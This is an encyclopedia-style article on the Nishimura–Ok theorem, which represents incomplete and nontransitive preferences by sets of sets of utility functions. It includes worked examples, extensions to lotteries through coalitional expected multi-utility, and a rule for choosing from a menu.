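# The Nishimura–Ok theorem: utility representation of incomplete and nontransitive preferences

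## Completeness, transitivity and what a single utility function requires

The Nishimura–Ok theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of preference and choice. Economists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives every option a number so that better options get higher numbers. This works only for preferences that rank every pair of options and contain no cycles. Nishimura and Ok proved in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2016) that continuous preferences lacking one or both of these properties can still be represented by a set of sets of utility functions, instead of a single function. Their proof covers any compact metric space of options, such as a closed and bounded region of the plane.

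### Preference relations

An agent's preference relation R is the set of pairs of options (x, y) for which the agent considers x at least as good as y, written x R y. The agent strictly prefers x to y when x R y holds and y R x does not. When both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y. When neither holds, the options are incomparable, meaning that the agent does not consider either one better or the two equally good.

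Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because either may leave a person unable to say which option is better. Slightly improving one option distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Suppose Ana cannot choose between a week in Lisbon and a week's hiking in Norway, and the travel agent adds a free dinner to the Lisbon trip. Ana prefers Lisbon with the dinner to Lisbon without it. If she had been indifferent between the original holidays, she would now choose Lisbon, so if she still cannot choose, the original holidays were incomparable to her.

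A preference relation R is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks at least one as at least as good as the other. It is transitive if x R y and y R z together imply x R z. A relation that is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) is a preorder, whether or not it is complete.

A preference relation is quasitransitive if strict preference is transitive, even if indifference is not. It is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Transitivity implies quasitransitivity, which implies acyclicity, but Nishimura and Ok (2018) note in *Preference Structures* that neither converse holds. For example, someone who strictly prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z, has acyclic preferences that are not quasitransitive.

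### What one function can represent

A utility function u represents R when, for all options x and y,

x R y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Any relation with such a representation is complete and transitive, simply because real numbers stand in a line:

- Of the two numbers u(x) and u(y), one is at least as large as the other, so x R y or y R x.
- If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so x R z.

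It follows that no choice of numbers, however ingenious, will represent a relation that has gaps or breaks transitivity.

Conversely, completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function when there are finitely many options, but not in general. Suppose an agent ranks points (a, b) in the plane as a dictionary orders words, preferring the larger a and, when the first coordinates are equal, the larger b. This ranking is complete and transitive. A utility function u for it would need u(a, 1) > u(a, 0) for every real number a, which leaves an interval between the two values. The intervals for different values of a cannot overlap, so each contains a different rational number. But there are uncountably many values of a and only countably many rationals, so no such function exists.

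Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem excludes cases like this by requiring continuity. A relation R is continuous if x R y holds whenever xₙ tends to x, yₙ tends to y, and xₙ R yₙ for every n. The dictionary ranking is not continuous, since it places (1/n, 0) above (0, 1) for every n but places the limit (0, 0) below (0, 1). Debreu proved that on ordinary spaces of options, including the bundles of goods in consumer theory, every complete, transitive and continuous relation has a continuous utility function. More generally, a complete preorder has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of options such that, whenever y is strictly better than x, some member of the set is at least as good as x and no better than y. Bosi, Estevan and Raventós (2024) record this as a well-known result in *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities*.

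John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved the corresponding theorem for risk, in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory. Here the options are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. Their theorem needs one more condition, the independence axiom: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change how the agent ranks them. If Ana prefers lottery p to lottery q, Ana should also prefer "heads p, tails r" to "heads q, tails r", whatever r is. In the general form that Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, give, a relation on lotteries is complete, transitive, continuous and independent exactly when there is a bounded continuous function u on outcomes such that

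p R q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q),

where E(u, p) is the average of u weighted by the probabilities in p. An agent of this kind is an expected-utility maximiser. Hara and colleagues regard continuity as a technical condition that no experiment could test, and the other three as substantive claims about behaviour. Most of the later work on weakening the theorem went into independence. Completeness and transitivity got much less attention.

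### Grounds for doubt

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were uneasy about completeness. In a passage quoted in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004), they conceded that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide" between two alternatives, and suggested that a theory without the assumption would need a utility with many dimensions. They never published the details. Robert Aumann took up the question in 1962 and became one of the strongest critics of completeness, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. Having no opinion about two alternatives is much less obviously a mistake than contradicting oneself.

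People disagree about completeness partly because they disagree about what a preference is. If it is a state of mind, it can easily be incomplete, since people are often undecided. Incompleteness is harder to observe when preferences are inferred from choices, because a person who has to take one of two options will take one. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok therefore treat the relation revealed by pairwise choices as complete, and expect difficult decisions to show up as failures of transitivity.

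Groups give clearer cases, because a group can lack either property even when all its members have both. Suppose three voters rank three proposals, from best to worst, as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Under the Pareto ordering, a proposal is at least as good as another if every voter thinks so. The voters split on every pair, so this ordering ranks none of them. Majority voting ranks every pair, but in a cycle: a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. A single person weighing price against comfort and safety is in much the same position, with criteria in place of voters.

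Transitivity can also fail because the agent cannot perceive small differences. R. Duncan Luce modelled this in 1956 with what Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, writes as

x R y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε,

where ε is the "just noticeable difference". Let ε be 1 and let there be three options, worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The agent notices only differences above 1. So 0 ties with 0.6, and 0.6 ties with 1.2, yet 1.2 beats 0. The relation is complete. It is also quasitransitive, since two noticeable steps in the same direction add up to a noticeable one. It is not transitive: 0 is at least as good as 0.6, and 0.6 at least as good as 1.2, but 0 is not at least as good as 1.2. The worths 0, 0.6 and 1.2 do not themselves form a utility function for this relation, and nothing else does either, because the two ties would require all three options to have the same number.

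The threshold example shows that the free-dinner test separates ties from gaps only for agents whose preferences are transitive. The agent strictly prefers 1.2 to 0, but both tie with 0.6. Improving the option from 0 to 1.2 therefore does not break its tie with 0.6.

These examples could be explained by an agent who has an ordinary ranking but cannot perceive small differences. Nishimura shows that an observer can often recover such a ranking by comparing how two options fare against others. For example, 1.2 and 0.6 tie with each other, but only 1.2 beats 0. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments are harder to explain this way. He used a series of five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Between neighbouring gambles, where the odds looked about the same, some subjects regularly chose the bigger prize, but between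 the two ends of the series they chose the better odds. These choices form a cycle of strict preferences, with no ties. Tversky had selected these subjects because they showed such tendencies in a preliminary session, so the result is evidence that cycles occur but little evidence of how common they are. Hara and colleagues count it as the start of a long run of experiments that found strict cycles in choices between risky prospects, and Nishimura cites similar findings for choices between rewards at different dates.

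### Two partial repairs

One way to describe an incomplete relation is to use several utility functions and require them all to agree. A set U of functions is a multi-utility representation of R when

x R y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

In Ana's case, U might have two members, one scoring comfort and the other adventure. Lisbon scores higher on comfort and Norway on adventure, so neither is at least as good as the other. A free dinner raises Lisbon's scores a little, but Norway still scores higher on adventure, so Ana stays undecided.

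Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, brought this idea into decision theory, representing preferences that are "not too incomplete" by giving each option a list of numbers instead of one. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, then found that the conditions for a representation are weak if the set U may be infinite. If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has one. To prove this, for each option a, let uₐ(x) be 1 if x R a and 0 otherwise. If x R y, then by transitivity x R a whenever y R a, so uₐ(x) ≥ uₐ(y) for every a. Conversely, suppose that uₐ(x) ≥ uₐ(y) for every a, and take a = y. Since y R y, this function is 1 at y, so it is also 1 at x, which means x R y.

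These functions jump between 0 and 1, and finding continuous ones is harder. Evren and Ok did so for continuous preorders on a wide class of spaces. Finite sets of functions are harder to obtain, but another of their theorems gives a finite set of semicontinuous functions for preorders in which every collection of mutually incomparable options is finite. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2018), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, claimed that this theorem was incorrect. Bosi, Estevan and Raventós later withdrew the supposed counterexample, which does not satisfy the theorem's hypotheses, and said they believe the theorem is right.

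But a multi-utility representation cannot describe nontransitive preferences, however large U is. If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z) for every function u in U, then u(x) ≥ u(z) for every u in U.

Intransitive preferences become possible if "every" gives way to "some". R is a justifiable preference when there is a set V of functions such that

x R y exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y) for at least one v in V.

*Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) develops the idea for choice under uncertainty, with one utility function and several probability distributions over the possible states of the world. An agent may choose an option if it looks as good as the alternative under at least one of the distributions. Hara and colleagues use the version with several utility functions.

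A justifiable preference is always complete, since any single v in V puts one of the two options at least as high as the other. An option x is strictly better than y only if v(x) > v(y) for every v in V. Strict preference is therefore transitive, which makes the relation quasitransitive, but indifference need not be transitive. Two functions are enough to represent Luce's agent, giving the options worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 the values (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The agent is indifferent between 0 and 0.6 because the first function gives them equal values, and between 0.6 and 1.2 because the second does. Both functions put 1.2 above 0, so the agent strictly prefers 1.2 to 0.

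On a finite set of options, every complete and quasitransitive relation is justifiable. V can consist of one utility function for each full ranking, without ties, that respects all the agent's strict preferences. If the agent does not strictly prefer y to x, at least one of those rankings puts x above y.

A multi-utility representation still requires transitivity, and a justifiable one still requires completeness. If Luce's agent meets a fourth option, d, and cannot compare it with any of the other three, both representations are impossible. The first would make 0 at least as good as 1.2, and the second would make d comparable to 0, because any utility function ranks the two. Neither can represent Tversky's cycles, even for an agent who ranks every pair, because the cycles violate acyclicity and therefore quasitransitivity. To describe preferences like these, Nishimura and Ok had to combine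 "some" and "every" in a single formula.

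## The Nishimura–Ok theorem: sets of sets of utility functions

Nishimura and Ok group utility functions into sets. An option x is at least as good as y if, in at least one set, every function rates x at least as high as y. Different sets can support different comparisons, so the comparisons need not fit into a single ranking. If the functions within each set disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked.

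### The maxmin and minmax forms

A collection 𝒰 of sets of continuous utility functions is a maxmin multi-utility representation of R when

x R y exactly when some set U in 𝒰 has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The name comes from another way of writing the condition. The functions in U all rate x at least as high as y exactly when the smallest of the differences u(x) − u(y) is at least 0. One such set is enough, so it suffices to look at the set where this minimum is largest:

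x R y exactly when max over U in 𝒰 of (min over u in U of [u(x) − u(y)]) ≥ 0.

With infinitely many sets there may be no largest minimum, and Bosi and colleagues write the formula with a supremum and an infimum instead. This can change the formula's meaning. If the minimums are −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, their supremum is 0, although no set supports x over y. This cannot happen when the collection is compact, because some set then attains the supremum.

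The dual, or minmax, form exchanges "some" and "every":

x R y exactly when every set U in 𝒰 contains a function u with u(x) ≥ u(y).

As a formula, the minimum over sets of the maximum over functions of u(x) − u(y) must be at least 0.

One can convert a maxmin representation into a minmax one by forming every set that results from picking one function from each original set. If all the functions in some original set rate x at least as high as y, every new set contains one of them. Otherwise, every original set contains a function that rates y strictly higher than x, and picking those functions gives a new set in which no function rates x at least as high as y.

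### A cycle with an unranked option

Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and cannot rank a fourth option, D, against any of them. Three sets of two functions represent these preferences:

| Set | Function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | second | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | first | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | second | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | first | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
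| 3 | second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

To compare A with B, subtract B's value from A's in each function. Set 1 gives 1 and 1, with minimum 1. Set 2 gives 2 and −3, and set 3 gives −3 and 2, so both have minimum −3. The largest of the three minimums is 1, so A is at least as good as B. The same calculation shows that B is not at least as good as A, and that A and D are incomparable:

| Comparison | Minimum in set 1 | Minimum in set 2 | Minimum in set 3 | Maximum |
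|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| B against A | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| A against D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D against A | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the signs in the last column matter, so replacing a 4 with 400 in any of the functions would not change the preferences.

Each set gives one step of the cycle. Set 1 contains the rankings C, D, A, B and A, B, D, C, from best to worst. A is above B in both, and every other pair appears in opposite orders. A similar pair of rankings exists for any comparison among finitely many options. One ranking has the two options at the bottom, in the right order, and the other has them at the top in the same order, with the rest reversed.

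Any representation of this agent's preferences needs at least three sets. Each set works like a multi-utility representation, so if one set ranked A above B and B above C, it would also rank A above C, and the agent could not strictly prefer C to A.

### Why every reflexive relation has a representation

Nishimura and Ok proved that every reflexive relation on a metric space (a set of options with a distance between each pair) has both a maxmin and a minmax representation with continuous functions. They also proved that if the space is compact and the relation is continuous, the collection of sets of functions and each set in it can be chosen to be compact.

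The general result follows from an elementary argument that extends the idea of giving each comparison its own set. For each pair (a, b) in R, let U(a, b) be the set of all continuous functions u with u(a) ≥ u(b). The only other inequalities u(x) ≥ u(y) that hold for every u in U(a, b) are those with x = y. To see why, take any two different options x and y such that (x, y) is not (a, b). Then y differs from b or x differs from a.

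- If y differs from b, let u be 0 everywhere except for a peak at y, narrow enough to leave out x and b. Then u(b) = 0 and u(a) is at least 0, so u belongs to U(a, b). But u(x) = 0, which is less than u(y).
- If x differs from a, let u be 0 everywhere except for a dip at x, narrow enough to leave out y and a. Then u(a) = 0 and u(b) is at most 0, so u again belongs to U(a, b). But u(x) is negative and u(y) = 0.

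Together, the sets U(a, b) therefore represent all the pairs in R, plus every pair (x, x). Since R is reflexive, it already contains the pairs (x, x), so the sets represent exactly R. A relation that is not reflexive has no maxmin representation, because u(x) ≥ u(x) holds for every function u.

In the result for compact spaces, the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at any option. Two sets of functions are close if each function in either set is close to some function in the other. A collection is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member.

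Compactness makes the represented relation continuous. Suppose xₙ R yₙ for every n, with xₙ → x and yₙ → y. For each n there is a set Uₙ in which every function rates xₙ at least as high as yₙ. By compactness, some subsequence of these sets converges to a set U in the collection. Each function u in U is then a limit of functions uₙ from the sets Uₙ. Since uₙ(xₙ) ≥ uₙ(yₙ), taking limits gives u(x) ≥ u(y). This holds for every u in U, so x R y. Nishimura and Ok point out in *Preference Structures* that in the minmax form it is enough for each individual set to be compact.

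Conversely, a continuous relation on a compact space has a compact representation. The sets U(a, b) are not compact, because they contain functions with arbitrarily large values and arbitrarily steep slopes. We therefore keep only the functions whose values lie between −1 and 1 and differ between any two options by no more than the distance between those options. The peaks and dips in the argument above still qualify if they are small enough, and each reduced set is compact by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem.

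The collection is compact too, because the pairs in R form a compact set and U(a, b) depends continuously on the pair (a, b). The pairs form a compact set because R is continuous, which makes it a closed subset of a compact space. The dependence is continuous because a function with u(a) ≥ u(b) can violate the condition for a nearby pair only by a small amount, and shrinking the function a little leaves enough room to correct it.

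### What the theorem rules out

Without the continuity condition, the theorem applies to every reflexive preference. With finitely many options, every reflexive preference satisfies the continuity condition, because a sequence of options can converge only by eventually staying at one of them.

Maxmin representations are much less restrictive than the earlier ones, as the case of four options shows. Four options form 12 ordered pairs of different options, and each pair may or may not belong to R, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, reflexive relations. A single utility function can represent 75 of them. Multi-utility representations cover 355 and justifiable ones cover 219, and both counts include those 75. Maxmin representations cover all 4,096.

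A maxmin representation is therefore no evidence that an agent's preferences are coherent. It shows only that they are reflexive and, if the representation is compact, continuous.

An observer also cannot treat the functions as the agent's actual criteria. In the four-option example, adding to set 1 any function that puts A above B leaves the preferences unchanged. An agent who weighs two criteria could have the same preference relation as one who weighs fifty.

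### The special cases

The earlier representations are special cases. In the maxmin form, a collection with just one set gives a multi-utility representation, and a collection whose sets each contain just one function gives a justifiable preference. In the minmax form, these two results are swapped. In either form, a single set containing a single function gives an ordinary utility function.

Luce's agent cannot perceive differences of 1 or less. The functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) represent this agent's preferences over three options worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The maxmin form puts each function in its own set, and the minmax form puts both in one set.

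The maxmin form can also handle the fourth option, d, which the agent cannot compare with any of the others. We replace each function with two copies, one giving d the value 2 and the other −1. The sets are then {(0, 0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1, −1)} and {(0, 1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, −1)}. The two copies in each set give the original three options the same values, but one ranks d above all three and the other ranks it below them.

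The same agent can face a continuous range of options, worth anything from 0 to 2. Each function then rises steadily except on one interval of length 1, where it is flat, and there is one function for each possible position of that interval. If two options differ by 1 or less, some function is flat across both and gives them equal values. If they differ by more than 1, no flat interval covers both, so every function gives the better one a higher value.

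With infinitely many options, though, a complete, quasitransitive and continuous relation may have no justifiable representation with continuous functions. Let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be options that tend to z, and let x and y be two other options away from that sequence. The agent strictly prefers x to y, and prefers both to every zₙ, but is indifferent between the two options in every other pair. In a justifiable representation, every function v must have v(x) > v(y) > v(zₙ) for every n. If v is continuous, v(y) is at least v(z), so v(x) > v(z). Since this holds for every function, the agent would have to strictly prefer x to z, but the agent is indifferent between them. The general theorem covers this relation, but the representation needs sets with more than one function.

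In a justifiable representation, x is strictly preferred to y only when every function rates x strictly higher. If the functions represent the interests of different people, this condition is stronger than a Pareto improvement, which requires only that nobody is worse off and at least one person is better off.

If the Pareto condition replaced it, continuous functions could not represent even Luce's agent on the range from 0 to 2. The agent strictly prefers every option worth slightly more than 1 to 0. Every function must therefore rate those options at least as high as 0, and by continuity it must rate 1 at least as high as 0. Since the agent does not strictly prefer 1 to 0, no function can rate 1 strictly higher, so every function gives 0 and 1 the same value. Every function must give 1 and 2 the same value for the same reason. Every function then gives 0 and 2 the same value, although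 the agent strictly prefers 2 to 0.

### Partly defined functions

Bosi and colleagues object that the maxmin representation is hard to construct and requires "a lot of information". The four-option example supports their objection. The agent makes only three comparisons between different options, but the representation uses six functions with four values each, or 24 numbers. Many of those numbers only cancel one another out. The values for D, for instance, have to vary enough that no set places it above or below any other option.

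Their alternative lets each function assign values to only some of the options. Then x R y holds when at least one function assigns values to both x and y, and every such function gives x at least as high a value as y. Two options are incomparable if no function assigns values to both, or if one function gives the first a higher value and another gives the second a higher value.

On this approach, three functions are enough to represent the cycle. The first assigns 2 to A and 1 to B, the second assigns 2 to B and 1 to C, and the third assigns 2 to C and 1 to A. A fourth function, defined only at D, represents the fact that D is at least as good as itself. Together the four functions use seven numbers instead of 24. This also seems a more natural description of an agent who has no view about D, because we don't have to attribute to the agent several conflicting views that happen to cancel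 out.

Bosi and colleagues add that continuity is easier to achieve with partly defined functions. But this also makes continuity less informative. On a metric space, a function defined at only two points is automatically continuous, so one such function for each comparable pair, together with one defined at each single option, represents any reflexive relation. These functions are little more than a list of the agent's comparisons. Like the general maxmin theorem, the method excludes no reflexive preference, so a stronger theory has to restrict which functions may appear.

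### Restricting the sets

Nishimura and Ok add a restriction of this kind in *Preference Structures*. They describe an agent by two relations. The core relation is a preorder containing the comparisons the agent finds obvious, such as preferring $10 for certain to $5 for certain. The other relation, R, is revealed by pairwise choices and is complete but may be nontransitive.

R must agree with the core relation wherever the core ranks two options, and it must be transitive whenever one of the steps is obvious. For example, if the agent chooses x over y, and y is obviously at least as good as z, then x R z.

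The corresponding representation has one set, U₀, that represents the core relation by itself. If every function in U₀ assigns x at least as high a value as y, every function in the other sets must do so too. If some function in U₀ also assigns x a strictly higher value, each of the other sets must contain a function that does. Nishimura and Ok prove that, if the space is compact and R is complete, such a representation exists exactly when the two relations fit together as described and the core relation is continuous.

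This restriction does exclude some preferences. If the agent chooses x over y, and y is obviously better than z, the agent cannot strictly prefer z to x, so a cycle of three strict preferences cannot contain an obvious step. Longer cycles still can. If the agent finds nothing obvious except that each option is as good as itself, R can again be any complete relation. How much the restriction excludes depends on how many comparisons the agent finds obvious.

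## Extending the representation to lotteries and to choice from a menu

The 2016 theorem deals with comparisons between two options. It places no special conditions on options that involve risk, and it does not determine what an agent with cyclic preferences would pick from three or more options. Hara and colleagues studied risk in a paper circulated in 2015 and published in *Econometrica* in 2019. Nishimura and Ok studied choice from larger menus in *Preference Structures*.

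### Coalitions of expected-utility maximisers

When the options are lotteries, the independence axiom restricts preferences a good deal, because one comparison fixes many others. If moving a 10% chance from prize B to prize A improves one lottery, then moving a 20% chance from B to A must improve any other. Hara and colleagues proved that a relation R on lotteries is reflexive and satisfies independence exactly when there is a collection 𝒰 of sets of bounded continuous utility functions such that

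p R q exactly when every set U in 𝒰 contains a function u with E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q).

This is the minmax form with expected utilities. Hara and colleagues think of each function as a "self" who maximises expected utility, and of each set as a coalition of selves. Each coalition contains every weighted average of its members. A coalition blocks p in favour of q if all its members strictly prefer q, and the agent considers p at least as good as q when no coalition does this. In the published version, they add that the theory suits decision-makers made up of several people, such as committees.

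We can construct the coalitions by forming, for each pair of lotteries where p R q fails, the coalition of all selves who strictly prefer q to p. Such selves exist because R is reflexive, so p and q must differ. This coalition blocks p in favour of q. The only other comparisons it blocks shift probability between prizes in the same proportions as the move from p to q does, and by independence the agent rejects those too. Together, the coalitions therefore block exactly the comparisons that the agent rejects.

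If the agent's preferences are complete, any two of these coalitions share a member. Two coalitions can have no common member only if one contains everyone who strictly prefers q to p and the other contains everyone who strictly prefers p to q. The agent would then reject both p R q and q R p, which contradicts completeness. Conversely, if every two coalitions share a member, the preferences are complete. If one coalition blocked p in favour of q and another blocked q in favour of p, their common member would strictly prefer each lottery to the other, which is impossible.

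Other axioms restrict the coalitions differently. Every row of the table assumes reflexivity and independence, and the rows with continuity also assume a compact set of prizes.

| Further conditions on R | Coalitions that represent R |
|---|---|
| None | Any convex sets |
| Completeness | Any two share a member |
| Continuity | Each is compact, and so is the collection |
| Completeness, continuity | Compact, and any two share a member |
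| Completeness, continuity, acyclicity | Compact, and all share a member |
| Completeness, continuity, quasitransitivity | A single compact coalition |
| Transitivity, continuity | Each has one member |
| Completeness, transitivity, continuity | A single coalition with one member |

An agent with complete preferences strictly prefers p to q exactly when every member of some coalition does. If one self belongs to every coalition, that self shares all the agent's strict preferences. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because the self's expected utility would have to rise at every step. If there is only one coalition, the agent's preference is justifiable and therefore quasitransitive.

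The row for transitivity and continuity corresponds to the theorem Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004. It gives a multi-utility representation with expected utilities. The set of functions is unique up to changes that cannot affect the ranking, such as adding constants or including weighted averages of functions already in it.

Dubra and colleagues asked whether their theorem also holds for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, drawn from any set of prizes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that the theorem holds if the set of prizes is countable and fails if the set is uncountable. Leonetti also showed that reflexivity and independence guarantee a coalitional representation for any set of prizes, even an uncountable one.

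The 2004 theorem also applies to group decisions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers a planner and a group of individuals who all have such preferences. Its weakest requirement is that if every individual prefers one lottery to another, the planner must not prefer the second to the first. Under some conditions on the sets of utility functions, this requirement implies that at least one of the planner's utility functions is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with one taken from each individual.

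In their 2015 paper, Hara and colleagues could not determine how transitivity restricts the coalitions when preferences are not continuous, or what acyclicity and quasitransitivity imply when preferences are incomplete.

### An agent governed by majority

Suppose an agent has three selves, u, v and w, who value three prizes as follows:

| Self | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 |
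| w | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The coalitions are the three pairs of selves, together with the weighted averages of each pair. We can ignore the averages when working out the preferences, because they preserve any strict preference that both members of the pair share.

The three selves rank the prizes as the three voters in the earlier majority cycle ranked their proposals. Any two selves form a coalition, so the majority decides, and the agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except transitivity. They are complete because any two coalitions share a self. They are continuous because each self's expected utility is continuous and there are only three selves. They satisfy independence because mixing p and q with the same third lottery multiplies every difference E(u, p) − E(u, q) by the same positive number. An earlier theory by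 Peter Fishburn also allowed cyclic preferences over lotteries, but only for agents who violate independence.

Randomising does not help this agent settle on an option. By independence, moving probability from B to A is always an improvement, as is moving it from C to B or from A to C. Every lottery gives some probability to at least one prize, so the agent strictly prefers some other lottery to it.

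### Agents without strict cycles

Acyclicity removes this difficulty. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, continuous and acyclic, and let u now be a self who belongs to every coalition. The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if u does too. Since u maximises expected utility, some sure prize is at least as good for u as any lottery over the available prizes. The agent therefore strictly prefers none of these lotteries to that prize and, by completeness, considers the prize at least as good as each of them.

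Hara and colleagues use the same device to extend John Nash's theorem on games. They replace each player with one self who belongs to all of that player's coalitions. The new game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, possibly in mixed strategies, where players choose at random. This equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game, because any player who strictly preferred to deviate would have a self who did too.

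*Coalitional strategic games* shows that players with cyclic preferences also have an equilibrium if each has only two pure strategies. With three, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if the majority agent is the only player and chooses among A, B and C, no pure or mixed strategy is best.

Agents with acyclic preferences can still behave in ways that look inconsistent. In experiments that go back to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1968, many people chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but asked a higher price to sell the second gamble than the first. Quasitransitive preferences cannot produce this preference reversal. If p is strictly better than q, any sum of money strictly better than p is also strictly better than q, so the minimum selling price of p cannot be lower than that of q.

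Hara and colleagues found, to their surprise, that acyclic preferences can produce it. Suppose gamble p gives a 90% chance of $40 and gamble q a 30% chance of $100. The agent has two coalitions, {u, v} and {v, w}, again with their averages. For u, utility equals money. For v, it rises steadily up to $10 and is then flat. For w, it rises a tenth of the way to its maximum by $10, stays flat until $40, and climbs steadily to its maximum at $100. Each self would accept any sum above these amounts in exchange for the gamble:

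| Self | Gamble p | Gamble q |
|---|---|---|
| u | $36 | $30 |
| v | $9 | $3 |
| w | $9 | $53 |

The agent strictly prefers p to q because u and v both rank p higher. To sell a gamble, the agent needs a sum that every utility in at least one coalition ranks above the gamble. For p, any sum over $9 is enough for v and w. For q, the coalition with the lowest threshold is u and v, and the sum must exceed $30. So the agent sells the gamble it prefers for less. The preferences are acyclic because v belongs to both coalitions. Hara and colleagues conclude that experimenters cannot safely infer which gamble people prefer from the prices they put on each.

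Risk aversion also has weaker consequences than usual. Hara and colleagues consider agents whose selves all prefer more money to less and are all risk-averse. If such an agent is indifferent between two assets, any portfolio of the two is at least as good as either, even if the agent's preferences are incomplete. Every coalition contains a self who finds the second asset at least as good as the first, and risk aversion makes that self rate the portfolio at least as high as the first asset. So no coalition can block the portfolio in favour of the first asset, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

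With three assets, the result fails even for quasitransitive preferences. In their counterexample, rescaled here to dollars, x pays $300 for certain and y pays $1,200 with probability 5/8. The third asset, z, pays $2,400 with probability 3/8, and only when y also pays. There is one coalition, made up of two selves and their averages. The first self values every dollar equally. The second values each dollar above $300 at one-seventh of a dollar. The last column gives the value of a portfolio with one third in x and two thirds in z:

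| Self | x | y | z | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 750 | 900 | 700 |
| Second | 300 | 268 | 225 | 250 |

The first self ranks z above y and y above x, while the second ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, so the agent is indifferent between any two of the assets. But both selves rank y above the portfolio. An agent who is indifferent between all three assets can therefore be worse off with a mixture of them than with y alone.

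### Disagreement about probabilities

The selves in these examples agree on the probabilities and differ only in what they value. But incomplete preferences can also reflect incomplete beliefs, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes. Hara and colleagues left uncertainty about probabilities as an open problem. In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) apply the maxmin form to beliefs. Their agents have one utility function and a collection of sets of probability distributions. A gamble f is at least as good as g if, in at least one set, every distribution gives f at least as high an expected utility as g.

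Nakamura and Yanagita replace transitivity with a weaker condition. If a sure prize x is at least as good as a gamble, and the gamble is at least as good as a sure prize y, then x must be at least as good as y. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every two sets in the collection share a distribution.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains, the agent's utility equals money, and one set contains all chances of rain from 20% to 40% while another contains all chances from 60% to 80%. Because of the second set, the agent finds the bet at least as good as $60. Because of the first, the agent finds $40 at least as good as the bet, yet still prefers $60 to $40. If the ranges are instead 20% to 60% and 40% to 80%, they overlap and the condition holds. But both ranges now include chances above and below 50%, so the agent cannot rank the bet against $50. Overlap therefore produces a kind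 of transitivity here and can coexist with incompleteness, whereas in the coalitional form it produced completeness.

If there are only two possible states of the world, such as rain and no rain, any agent who satisfies both completeness and the weaker condition maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution. With three states, cycles are possible again. Suppose three forecasters are each certain of a different state, and the agent follows the majority. Let A pay 2, 0 and 1 in the three states, B pay 1, 2 and 0, and C pay 0, 1 and 2. The agent satisfies both conditions but prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the same cycle as with u, v and w.

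### Choosing from a menu

Economists usually assume that people choose an option that no other option beats. The majority agent has no such option when A, B and C are all available. Nishimura and Ok propose a two-step choice rule that uses both the core relation of obvious comparisons and the relation R revealed by pairwise choices.

1. Discard every option that is obviously worse than another option on the menu.
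2. Choose from the top cycle of the remaining options. This is the smallest non-empty group whose members each strictly beat everything outside the group.

The top cycle also has an equivalent definition that makes it easier to compute. An option belongs to it exactly when a chain of comparisons in R leads from that option to every other remaining option. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) notes that several authors have reinvented the idea and that one of its other names is the Smith set.

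For the majority agent, let a comparison be obvious when u, v and w all rank the two options the same way. No comparison among A, B and C is obvious, so the first step discards nothing. Any group of one or two options has a member that loses to an option outside it. So the top cycle is the whole menu, and the agent may choose any of the three.

The first step matters when the menu also includes A′, which is A with a small fee that lowers its value by 0.1 for every self. A′ still beats B by two selves to one. Since B beats C and C beats A, a chain leads from A′ to every other option, so the top cycle of the full menu would include A′. Unless the first step discarded A′, the agent would be willing to choose it even though all three selves prefer A.

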